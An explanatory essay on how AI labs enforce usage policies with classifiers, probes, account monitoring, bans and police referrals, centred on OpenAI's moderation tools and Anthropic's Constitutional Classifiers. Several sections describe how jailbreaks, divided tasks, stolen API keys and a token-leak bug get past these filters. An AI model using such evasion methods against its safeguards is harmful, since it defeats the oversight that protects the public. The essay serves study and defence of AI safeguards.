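Labs enforce much of their usage policies with classifiers. OpenAI's first classifiers gave developers a label and left them to act on it. Labs now also run filters that block replies directly, but the strictest cover only a few subjects, such as biological weapons.

A classifier usually gives each text a score, such as the probability that it is harmful. The operator sets a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. A low threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Three measures describe how well this works:

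- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. If it flags 95 of 100 harmful prompts, its recall is 95%.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.

A lab can change all three by moving the threshold, but precision also depends on how common harmful prompts are, which the lab can't choose.

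### GPT-3's content filter

Like GPT-3, OpenAI's early content filter worked by predicting the next token. A developer's software sent it a text followed by the word "Label:", and the filter predicted 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How does the content filter work?*, OpenAI built the filter to err on the side of caution.

Developers could reduce the false positives by setting a threshold. robgon-art's *Get warning level of text from GPT-3* (2021), a developer's code for using the filter, accepted a 2 only if the filter gave that label a probability of at least 70%. Otherwise it used whichever of the other two labels was more likely. According to a comment in the code, a 2 was probably real at that threshold.

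The content filter could still flag harmless text. In the forum thread *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe*, a developer had used GPT-3 to list animals, including a bee, a duck and a cockroach. The filter put the probability that the list was unsafe at 70.16%, just above the threshold of 70.12%. The first person to reply read the rule backwards and told the developer that the list had passed. The mistake was easy to make because the code expressed the threshold as a logarithm, -0.355. Applying the rule that way would have let through the text the filter rated most likely to be unsafe.

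Developers also couldn't tell from the three labels what was wrong with a text. By November 2021, OpenAI was testing filters for specific kinds of content with some customers.

### The moderation endpoint

In August 2022, OpenAI launched the moderation endpoint, a free service that gives a text a separate score for each kind of harm. It covered sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). OpenAI held back a fifth category, harassment, for more work. The endpoint covered four of the nine kinds of content that OpenAI had banned in 2021, and left out spam and deception, among others.

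*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built the classifier. The team trained a small GPT model to give eight scores, five for the main categories, including harassment, and three for severe forms: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. The definitions allowed for some context. For example, sex education did not count as undesired sexual content, and people could quote a hateful remark to comment on it.

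The people who labelled the training examples were inconsistent when their instructions were vague. OpenAI held regular sessions on difficult cases and audited the labels. For each category, auditors checked ten samples that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model had scored above 50%. Measuring how often auditors agreed with labellers was not very useful, because a labeller who marked everything as safe would nearly always be right.

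Harmful examples were also hard to find. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current version of a model helps choose the examples that people label next. The selection combined random examples, examples with high scores for harm, and examples with scores near 50%, where the model was least certain. In an experiment, about 40% of the examples chosen this way belonged to at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of random ones.

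OpenAI also used GPT-3 to write examples for the rarest categories. An early version of the classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. To correct this bias, the team wrote sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object, such as a black blanket, and labelled only the sentences about people as hateful. This reduced the bias but did not remove it.

#### How accurate it was

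Markov and colleagues compared their model with Perspective API, a tool for screening online comments. They used a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. On OpenAI's own test data, their model scored 0.80 for hate, compared with 0.69 for Perspective, and 0.74 for violence, compared with 0.52. But Perspective did better on four of five labels on a set of comments from its developer, Jigsaw.

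Each tool had an advantage on data labelled with definitions close to its own, so these results partly measure how well the definitions match. The fairer tests are two hate speech datasets from other sources that OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI's model scored higher on both, 0.65 to 0.60 and 0.91 to 0.88.

Only about 5% of the model's training examples were in a language other than English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested it on other languages. It also handled misspellings poorly, and it would label "I will kill you" as violent even if the line came from a novel.

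Some developers wanted a stricter tool. In the thread *Moderation Endpoint vs Content Filter alpha*, one found that the endpoint passed a crude insult that the old filter had marked as unsafe. The developer thought the endpoint didn't screen for text that was offensive in general. That seems right, because OpenAI chose to score particular harms, such as hate and violence, and a rude remark may involve neither.

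The endpoint is still free, and it now accepts images as well as text, according to OpenAI's *Moderation*. Developers decide what to do with the scores. In ChatGPT, OpenAI makes that decision itself, and it screens prompts, replies and uploaded files with tools that include an internal version of the endpoint (OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*). OpenAI also checks text generated in its Playground, a web page for trying out its models. It accepts some false positives there in order to miss less harmful content, as it explains in *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*

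### Models that apply a written policy

A lab that changes its rules has to relabel examples and retrain its classifier. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed a faster method, in which a language model reads the written policy and applies it. Experts write a rule and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, clarify the rule and try again.

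OpenAI wrote that this cut the time needed to revise a policy from months to hours. The method is useful partly because a disagreement can reveal an ambiguous rule as well as a mistake by the model. GPT-4 is too large to run cheaply on all traffic, but a lab can use its labels to train a much smaller classifier. OpenAI warned that GPT-4's judgments could be biased by its training, so people still had to check the results.

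In October 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models designed to screen prompts and replies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested them by giving them several policies at once, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model labelled 46.3% of examples correctly, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, a similar model that OpenAI uses internally. The scoring rule makes both figures lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies.

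OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples could still outperform the new models. The new models are also slow and expensive to run, so internally OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines. OpenAI sometimes starts showing the user a reply before Safety Reasoner has finished checking it, and intervenes if the check finds a problem.

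### Why most flagged prompts can be harmless

When harmful prompts are very rare, most of the prompts that even an accurate classifier flags are harmless. Suppose a lab receives 10 million prompts a day and 100 of them are requests for help with a biological weapon. A classifier with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.4% would flag about 95 of those requests, along with about 40,000 harmless prompts.

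- Harmful prompts flagged: 100 × 95% = 95
- Harmless prompts flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.4% ≈ 40,000

The classifier correctly passes 99.6% of harmless prompts, but only about one in 420 of the prompts it flags is harmful. If the lab blocked every flagged prompt, it would turn away 40,000 harmless requests a day. If people checked the flags first, they would have to read 40,000 harmless prompts to find 95 harmful ones.

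The lab could instead send the flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate classifier with, say, 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on the prompts it receives.

| | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first stage | 95 | about 40,000 | 0.24% |
| After the second stage | about 90 | about 400 | 18% |

The second stage removes 99% of the false positives and misses about five more harmful prompts. It needs little compute because it handles only 0.4% of the traffic. A false-positive rate of 1% may be hard to achieve in practice, because the first classifier has already misclassified every harmless prompt that reaches the second. Using two stages works best if the classifiers make different mistakes.

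Precision improves when harm is more common. If the share of harmful prompts were 0.04%, the same as the share that involved self-harm in OpenAI's sample, the first stage alone would have a precision of almost 9%.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Anthropic described filters that could stop its model Claude in the middle of a reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a subject. A non-expert would need correct, detailed help with many steps to make a chemical or biological weapon, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful.

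They illustrated this with their most successful tester, who got detailed answers to 60% of the questions. If an attacker has the same chance at each step of a ten-step process, and the steps are independent, the attacker will get detailed answers to all ten only 0.6% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because an attacker can try again and a jailbreak that works on one step may well work on the next.

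#### Training and thresholds

The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In chemistry, for example, it permits explanations of the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with buying restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers about both kinds of subject. Anthropic then translates and rewords these examples, and disguises some with known jailbreaks, to make the training data more varied. It also adds ordinary harmless text. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

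Anthropic trained one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. Users can therefore read the reply as the model writes it, though the start of a harmful reply may appear before the system stops it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype classifier system covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate. None of the jailbreaks they reported got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One appeared to, but only because a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier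 had flagged a reply.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have offered it to the public. The team built a more practical version to screen for chemical weapons content. The team chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under set limits. For instance, the filters could raise the refusal rate on ordinary conversations with several turns by at most half a percentage point.

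This version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for Claude alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals increased more for chemistry questions, so chemists and students were more likely than other users to have a harmless question refused.

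These results are promising, but the version that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks was too strict to use. The practical version passed a different test, and people did not attack it in the same way.

### The cheaper version of 2026

In further testing, Anthropic found a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and replies: some exchanges were recognizably harmful only when the two were read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a single classifier to judge each reply together with its prompt, which they describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Testers found serious jailbreaks about half as often, but the safeguards required 50% more computation.

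They then reduced the computation needed by screening in two stages. At first, a small classifier screened everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the final version, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a score from a weighted sum of Claude's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it writes. Because Claude already computes these, the probe adds almost no work. The team estimated that a probe on one open-weight model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

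The probe is hard to train because it has to score a reply before the reply is complete. A harmful reply and a harmless one can begin with the same sentence, but the training label applies to the whole conversation. The team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it. In training, the team also gave more weight to the passages the probe scored as most harmful, so the probe did not have to give a harmless opening a high score.

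If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the conversation. The system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. A two-stage system needs stages that make independent errors, and the team found that the errors of the probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it drew answers with at least half the usual detail on more than five of eight test questions.

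| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new system adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run Claude, assuming the older one adds about 23.7%, as it did in 2025.

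The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The new system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, they would have found three or four. This is encouraging, but one case is too few to establish a precise rate.

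The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second classifier. At that rate, the second classifier would check 550,000 of the 10 million daily prompts in the earlier example. The system would refuse 5,000 prompts a day, or one in 2,000. If only 100 of the 10 million prompts were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic can still reasonably accept that, because refusals would be rare and the harm it is trying to prevent is extreme.

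### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first stage has a simpler task than Anthropic's, which looks for signs of harm or a jailbreak. According to OpenAI's description, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, a fast classifier decides whether the text is related to biology. If it is, a classifier that uses more compute examines it.

OpenAI's first stage may miss less, because a subject should be easier to recognise than a disguised attack. But the second stage must also examine biology homework and ordinary medical questions. This design is reasonable if biology is a small part of the traffic and the second classifier is good at telling a student from someone who wants a weapon.

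Since GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted API requests by risk. If a user may be breaking its rules, OpenAI can delay the reply while it runs more checks, then either send it as normal or withhold it. A user wrongly flagged at this stage may face only a short wait. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about such a check does not in itself mean the user has broken a rule.

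How OpenAI filters cybersecurity requests depends partly on whether it keeps the customer's data. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a system that limits access when an organisation's suspicious activity passes a threshold. For customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through a reply, presumably because it can't examine the text later.

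### When a lab turns on its strictest filters

Labs add these filters when they think a model could help someone cause very serious harm. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, which rates a model's dangerous abilities by subject. In 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs, as "High" in biology and chemistry. That rating activated extra safeguards, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could give meaningful help with a biological weapon.

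It seems right for labs to act on the risk of a biological attack before the evidence is definitive. If they wait for proof, it may come from an attack, which would be far worse than inconveniencing some biologists by acting too early.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a comparable level called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It applies to models that could substantially help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic developed the Constitutional Classifiers as part of its commitments under this policy.

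OpenAI's framework also has a higher level, "Critical". In 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached it in cybersecurity. In tests run by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer when the browser opened a file. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development and safeguards against malicious users before release.

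#### Why the strictest filters cover few subjects

False positives are a better explanation than computing requirements for why strict filters remain narrow. Computing requirements used to be a good reason to limit them, but a probe needs little computation. Each new subject brings its own mistakes, and a filter strict enough to stop a determined attacker also stops many ordinary users. That may be worthwhile when a single failure could contribute to thousands of deaths, but it is harder to justify for insults or spam, where one more message does limited harm.

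A lab must also be able to define what it wants to block. It can list restricted chemicals and the steps for making them, then generate thousands of examples. This would be much harder for political campaigning, because OpenAI's rule depends on how the customer uses the text.

Anthropic screened for more topics in Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model, which it released in June 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's replies. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many prompts, so this figure is not directly comparable with the refusal rate of 0.05% in January, but it suggests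 that many more people were triggering the filters as the list grew.

Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the flagged questions, so a user whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer, though a weaker one. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the range of biology questions that triggered the switch "sometimes comically" broad. Latitude had used a similar fallback in 2021, switching to its own models when OpenAI's filter flagged a player's text in AI Dungeon.

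Anthropic has since adjusted the filters. With Claude Opus 5, it let every user look for security flaws in source code. It still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers do that more often. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5. The company expects the filters to keep blocking some harmless uses while it works on their accuracy.

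Besides using filters, labs train their models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But training alone can let many attacks through. Sharma and colleagues repeated a sample of their testers' attacks and found that 14% succeeded against Claude when safety training was its only protection. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the reply classifier too reduced it to 0.5%.

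### How well the filters resist attack

Skilled attackers have broken these systems. Paid testers found no complete universal jailbreak for Anthropic's first two-stage system, which had no probe, but experts outside the paid testing programme found one using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the research group FAR.AI have also tested versions of the filters.

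A jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a kind that had got past the older filters on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who isn't an expert may not notice which answers are wrong. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could weaken the model less, so a lab shouldn't rely on this effect.

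In June 2026, Anthropic judged that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. As of September, it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That finding is reassuring only to the extent that the testers were as skilled and persistent as real attackers. A filter that takes experts weeks to break will stop most people, but one successful attacker could share the method with others.

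### Intent and divided tasks

A classifier works only from the text, which often doesn't show what someone wants. A company's security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about the same flaw, and a stricter threshold would block both. With its rule on compiled programs, Anthropic tries to guess the purpose from the type of file, but some defenders need to examine compiled programs too. Labs therefore look for information outside the prompt, and they now apply looser filters to some customers whose identity and work they have checked.

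People can also divide a harmful task into parts that are harmless on their own, as some of the testers who attacked Anthropic's prototype tried to do. A classifier that judges the whole conversation can catch some attempts that one judging each message separately would miss, but not if the person spreads the questions over several conversations, accounts or companies. A filter that blocked every such question would be useless to chemistry students, who might ask the same things.

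## Monitoring accounts and banning users

Labs also monitor each account's activity over time to catch misuse spread over several conversations. They warn, suspend or ban users who break the rules, and report a small number of them to the police or a child-protection body.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's process usually starts with software that scans what people write and upload. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, so it can find copies of those images but not new ones. OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders.

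After the software flags an account or conversation, trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the rest of the conversation and the user's past behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke a rule, or pass the case on for a closer look.

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, what the law requires and whether the user has broken the rules before. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on sharing content, and limited or terminated access. Someone who asks ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material may get a warning or a temporary suspension at first, and may permanently lose the account after repeated violations, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*. OpenAI wants these interventions to interrupt the behaviour and direct people to help, as it explains in *Strengthening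 the fight against online child sexual abuse*. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

Developers can get warnings too. OpenAI lists spam, phishing, misuse of API keys and abnormal usage as possible reasons, and its notice may set a deadline for fixing the problem.

Banned users can appeal, though OpenAI's promises about appeals vary. In April 2026 it wrote that it reviews appeals to confirm the outcome. Its moderation page, updated six days later, said only that OpenAI "may" give users its reasons and "may" reassess a decision.

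### Why labs look at whole accounts

OpenAI looks beyond single messages mainly because some dangers become clear only over time. A question about someone's daily routine is harmless on its own, but it looks worrying after a week of angry messages about that person.

An account's history also helps separate persistent misuse from a filter's random mistakes. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless prompts, and a lab reviews every account that gets five flags in a month.

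- An ordinary user who sends 1,000 prompts a month would expect one false flag every two months. If the mistakes were independent, the user would reach five flags in only about one month in 5,800.
- Someone who sends 50 harmful prompts, of which the filter catches only a fifth, would expect ten flags and would reach five about 98% of the time.

So even a filter that misses most harmful prompts can find most of the people who keep sending them. But false flags are not really independent, because a toxicologist may trigger the same filter every working day. And a person who spreads the 50 prompts over ten accounts would get about one flag on each, so labs try to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

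Investigators use various clues to link accounts. In one 2025 case, the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages (OpenAI's *Cyber Operation*, 2025). But linking accounts is difficult. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company's system for detecting repeat offenders had missed a banned user's second account.

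OpenAI is also starting to use account history to adjust ChatGPT's answers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 announcement that if a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more cautious with information people could misuse. Giving a wrongly suspected user a vaguer answer does less harm than wrongly banning them, since they keep the account.

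#### What end-user identifiers add

A developer's API account may carry the traffic of thousands of people. An application with 20,000 users like the ordinary one above would produce about 10,000 false flags a month, and the ten flags from one persistent abuser would be impossible to notice among them.

In 2022, OpenAI asked developers to send an ID for each end user. These IDs let a lab count flags by person and ask the developer to block one user, instead of threatening to cut off the whole application. The ID doesn't have to reveal the user's name.

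However, the lab has to trust the developer to assign the codes properly. A dishonest developer could invent a new code for every request. Even a developer who assigns them honestly will give the same person two codes if that person signs up twice, and two applications will normally use different codes for someone who uses both.

### When a lab calls the police

OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk that a user will harm someone else. Before notifying them, staff investigate further and assess the risk using set criteria, and they consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

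O'Leary's letter followed an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, by someone whose account OpenAI had banned months earlier without telling the police. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria for alerting police more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT.

In a 2026 case in Florida, OpenAI detected a user's messages about killing his former girlfriend, reviewed them and told the FBI. The 25-year-old man had begun telling ChatGPT about the breakup in March. He described places she often went and wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he also described a plan to wait for her in the car park of a sports facility and shoot her if she rejected him. He claimed to have bought guns, though his lawyer later said he had none.

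In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). By then he was also threatening the woman's family. Officers visited the woman, who had kept screenshots, and learned that he had been harassing her from a series of app-generated phone numbers. Police arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking. He received eight years of probation.

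This looks like a good use of the power to report. The messages were specific, and the woman's evidence confirmed that he was harassing her. But the file contained only the man's side of the conversation. An officer who read it saw signs of rehearsal and planning but could not tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged or discouraged him.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or more than two a day. It gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that it gave no baseline for comparison. The figure would mean more if OpenAI also published how many referrals led the police to a real danger. A looser threshold will catch more people like the man in Florida, but it will also send officers to the homes of people who were only venting. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027,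 according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic has also reported users. In the blog post *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counts two reports to police within six weeks, one of them about an alleged threat against Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa objects that the company has not published a threshold for such reports.

### How many accounts labs ban

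Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals every six months. The percentages below are approximate, because the company rounds its figures and may decide an appeal in a later period than the ban.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
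| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, or about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each ban would take more than 650 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Software therefore probably makes most of these decisions, with people involved mainly in serious cases and appeals.

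The share of successful appeals also tripled, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them. At least 42,000 people lost their accounts wrongly, or for reasons that Anthropic decided not to uphold. The total is probably higher, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the rest had been as likely to win, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans, but that is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and some banned accounts may not have belonged to real people.

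It isn't clear how many of the bans involved harmful use. In August 2025, Anthropic described them as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, its description also included violations of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. A person banned for using Claude from an unsupported country may have done nothing harmful with it. The wider definition can't explain the jump in 2026, though, because the figure for late 2025 was already based on it.

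Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons in 2025. It based a study of cyber abuse on 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The study may not include every account banned for cyber abuse, but the total number of bans is a poor measure of how many dangerous attackers a lab has caught.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, where the company publishes its enforcement data, gives no overall count of bans or appeals. OpenAI also files yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, but these cover only users in the EU and a list of services that includes ChatGPT but not the API. The figures in these reports are hard to interpret because, as OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains, the company counts removing an item and closing the account as two separate actions. It also files warnings under suspensions,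 so the suspension totals include users who never lost access.

#### Reports of child sexual abuse material

OpenAI and Anthropic both send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American body that reviews them and passes them to the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 and Anthropic sent 15,079. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown material.

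OpenAI's total is more than eight times as large, but this doesn't show that its users behave worse. ChatGPT can produce images, while Claude mainly produces text. OpenAI checks both the images its models generate and those users upload, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It may also file several reports about the same user or image, and it counts supplementary reports separately.

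Anthropic's figures rose from 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second. Part of the increase may come from better detection. In August 2025 the company mentioned only hash matching, but by January 2026 it was also using classifiers.

#### Misuse that nobody detected

None of these figures shows how much misuse the labs missed. A lab that bans a million accounts may have found nearly all the abusive ones or only a tenth of them. A rise in bans may come from more misuse, more users, better detection, or one operator automatically opening thousands of accounts.

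A lab could estimate how much misuse it misses by checking a random sample of conversations that its systems did not flag. But serious misuse is so rare that the sample would have to be very large. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Nearly all of those would be private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. A model could read them instead, but it might miss the same misuse that the lab's other systems missed.

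### Threat reports

Labs also publish case studies of the more serious misuse they find. OpenAI published its first in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had described more than 40 networks of accounts (OpenAI, 2025).

Many cases start with information from outside the lab. OpenAI began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a tip from WhatsApp, according to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how OpenAI followed up AI-generated posts on social media and found a Russian campaign to promote a fake think tank. Outside information is useful because a lab can see someone write a flattering article or a friendly message, but not where it goes or who pays for it. The lab may not even see all the writing, because some operators use different companies' models for different steps, as OpenAI notes in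 *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

#### How OpenAI identifies and rates a campaign

In June 2026 OpenAI described two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that had produced comments and images about American technology policy. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) relied partly on the operators' requests to ChatGPT as evidence. The operators wrote in Chinese, asked for comments in the voices of ordinary Americans, and had ChatGPT edit work reports that described how to keep fake accounts from being detected. OpenAI concluded from this that one group probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients, but it could not establish exactly whom the other group worked for.

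OpenAI also tries to assess how much a campaign achieved. It rated the second campaign as Category One on the Breakout Scale, meaning the activity stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading. Most of the posts it found got little or no response.

One of the two groups had argued that data centres raise electricity bills, and the other was connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI has a commercial interest in both subjects, and linking criticism of data centres to China could help it in a domestic argument. To its credit, OpenAI wrote that the concerns about energy prices already existed and that the campaign had not visibly changed opinion. But outsiders can't check the ban decisions or see which campaigns OpenAI chose not to write about. Its more recent reports cover other subjects. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from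 October 2026, describes Russian and Iranian operations that used invented journalists and a fake think tank.

#### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical, so the report shows what capable attackers have tried but not how often they try it.

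Several cases show how much an attacker can do before being banned. In one, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it if they had. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but a ban doesn't recover data already stolen.

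Another group, which Anthropic believes was based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. They had Claude search for flaws in security products around the clock, and one of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Anthropic argues that an attacker's apparent sophistication no longer indicates whether a state or a lone individual is responsible. This makes investigation harder, because a lab can't assume that an amateur's account is a low priority.

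The report also describes a serious weakness in account monitoring. When attackers use stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to the lab, their activity appears under the victim's name. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them and mixing the requests with the owners' normal traffic. Banning those accounts would have punished the victims. Only one case of misuse in the report, an illicit distillation, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

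### What monitoring costs in privacy

To look for patterns over weeks, a lab must keep a record of what people wrote, and others can then ask for that record. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' data and disclosed content from 84 accounts. In the next six months, the number of requests nearly doubled to 146, which is still small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI discloses data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that could involve death or serious injury.

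Many people also dislike the idea of staff reading their conversations. In 2025, OpenAI mentioned in a long blog post that it sent some chats to human reviewers and might report them to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' angry reaction. People tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a friend, and some may stop asking for help if they think a stranger could read their messages.

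OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see, has them work in secure systems and binds them to confidentiality. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks but can't remove it. The AI Dungeon stories that leaked in 2021 came from a contractor who was labelling them to improve detection. If a model did the first review, people would read fewer conversations, although a person should still check before a lab calls the police.

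Labs can learn some things without examining individual users. Anthropic studies how people use Claude at work by analysing millions of anonymised conversations. A similar analysis could reveal that a new kind of scam was spreading. But to ban the scammers, the lab would have to undo the anonymity by linking the conversations back to accounts.

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the lab doesn't store their prompts and replies. Anthropic uses such settings, where eligible, for outside organisations that test its models, and hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want the same protection. The lab can still run its filters while it handles a request, but investigators can't read the conversation later. If the lab discovers a new type of attack in June, it can't search these customers' May traffic for earlier examples. Blocking harmful requests as they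 arrive, as OpenAI does in cybersecurity, therefore matters more for these customers.

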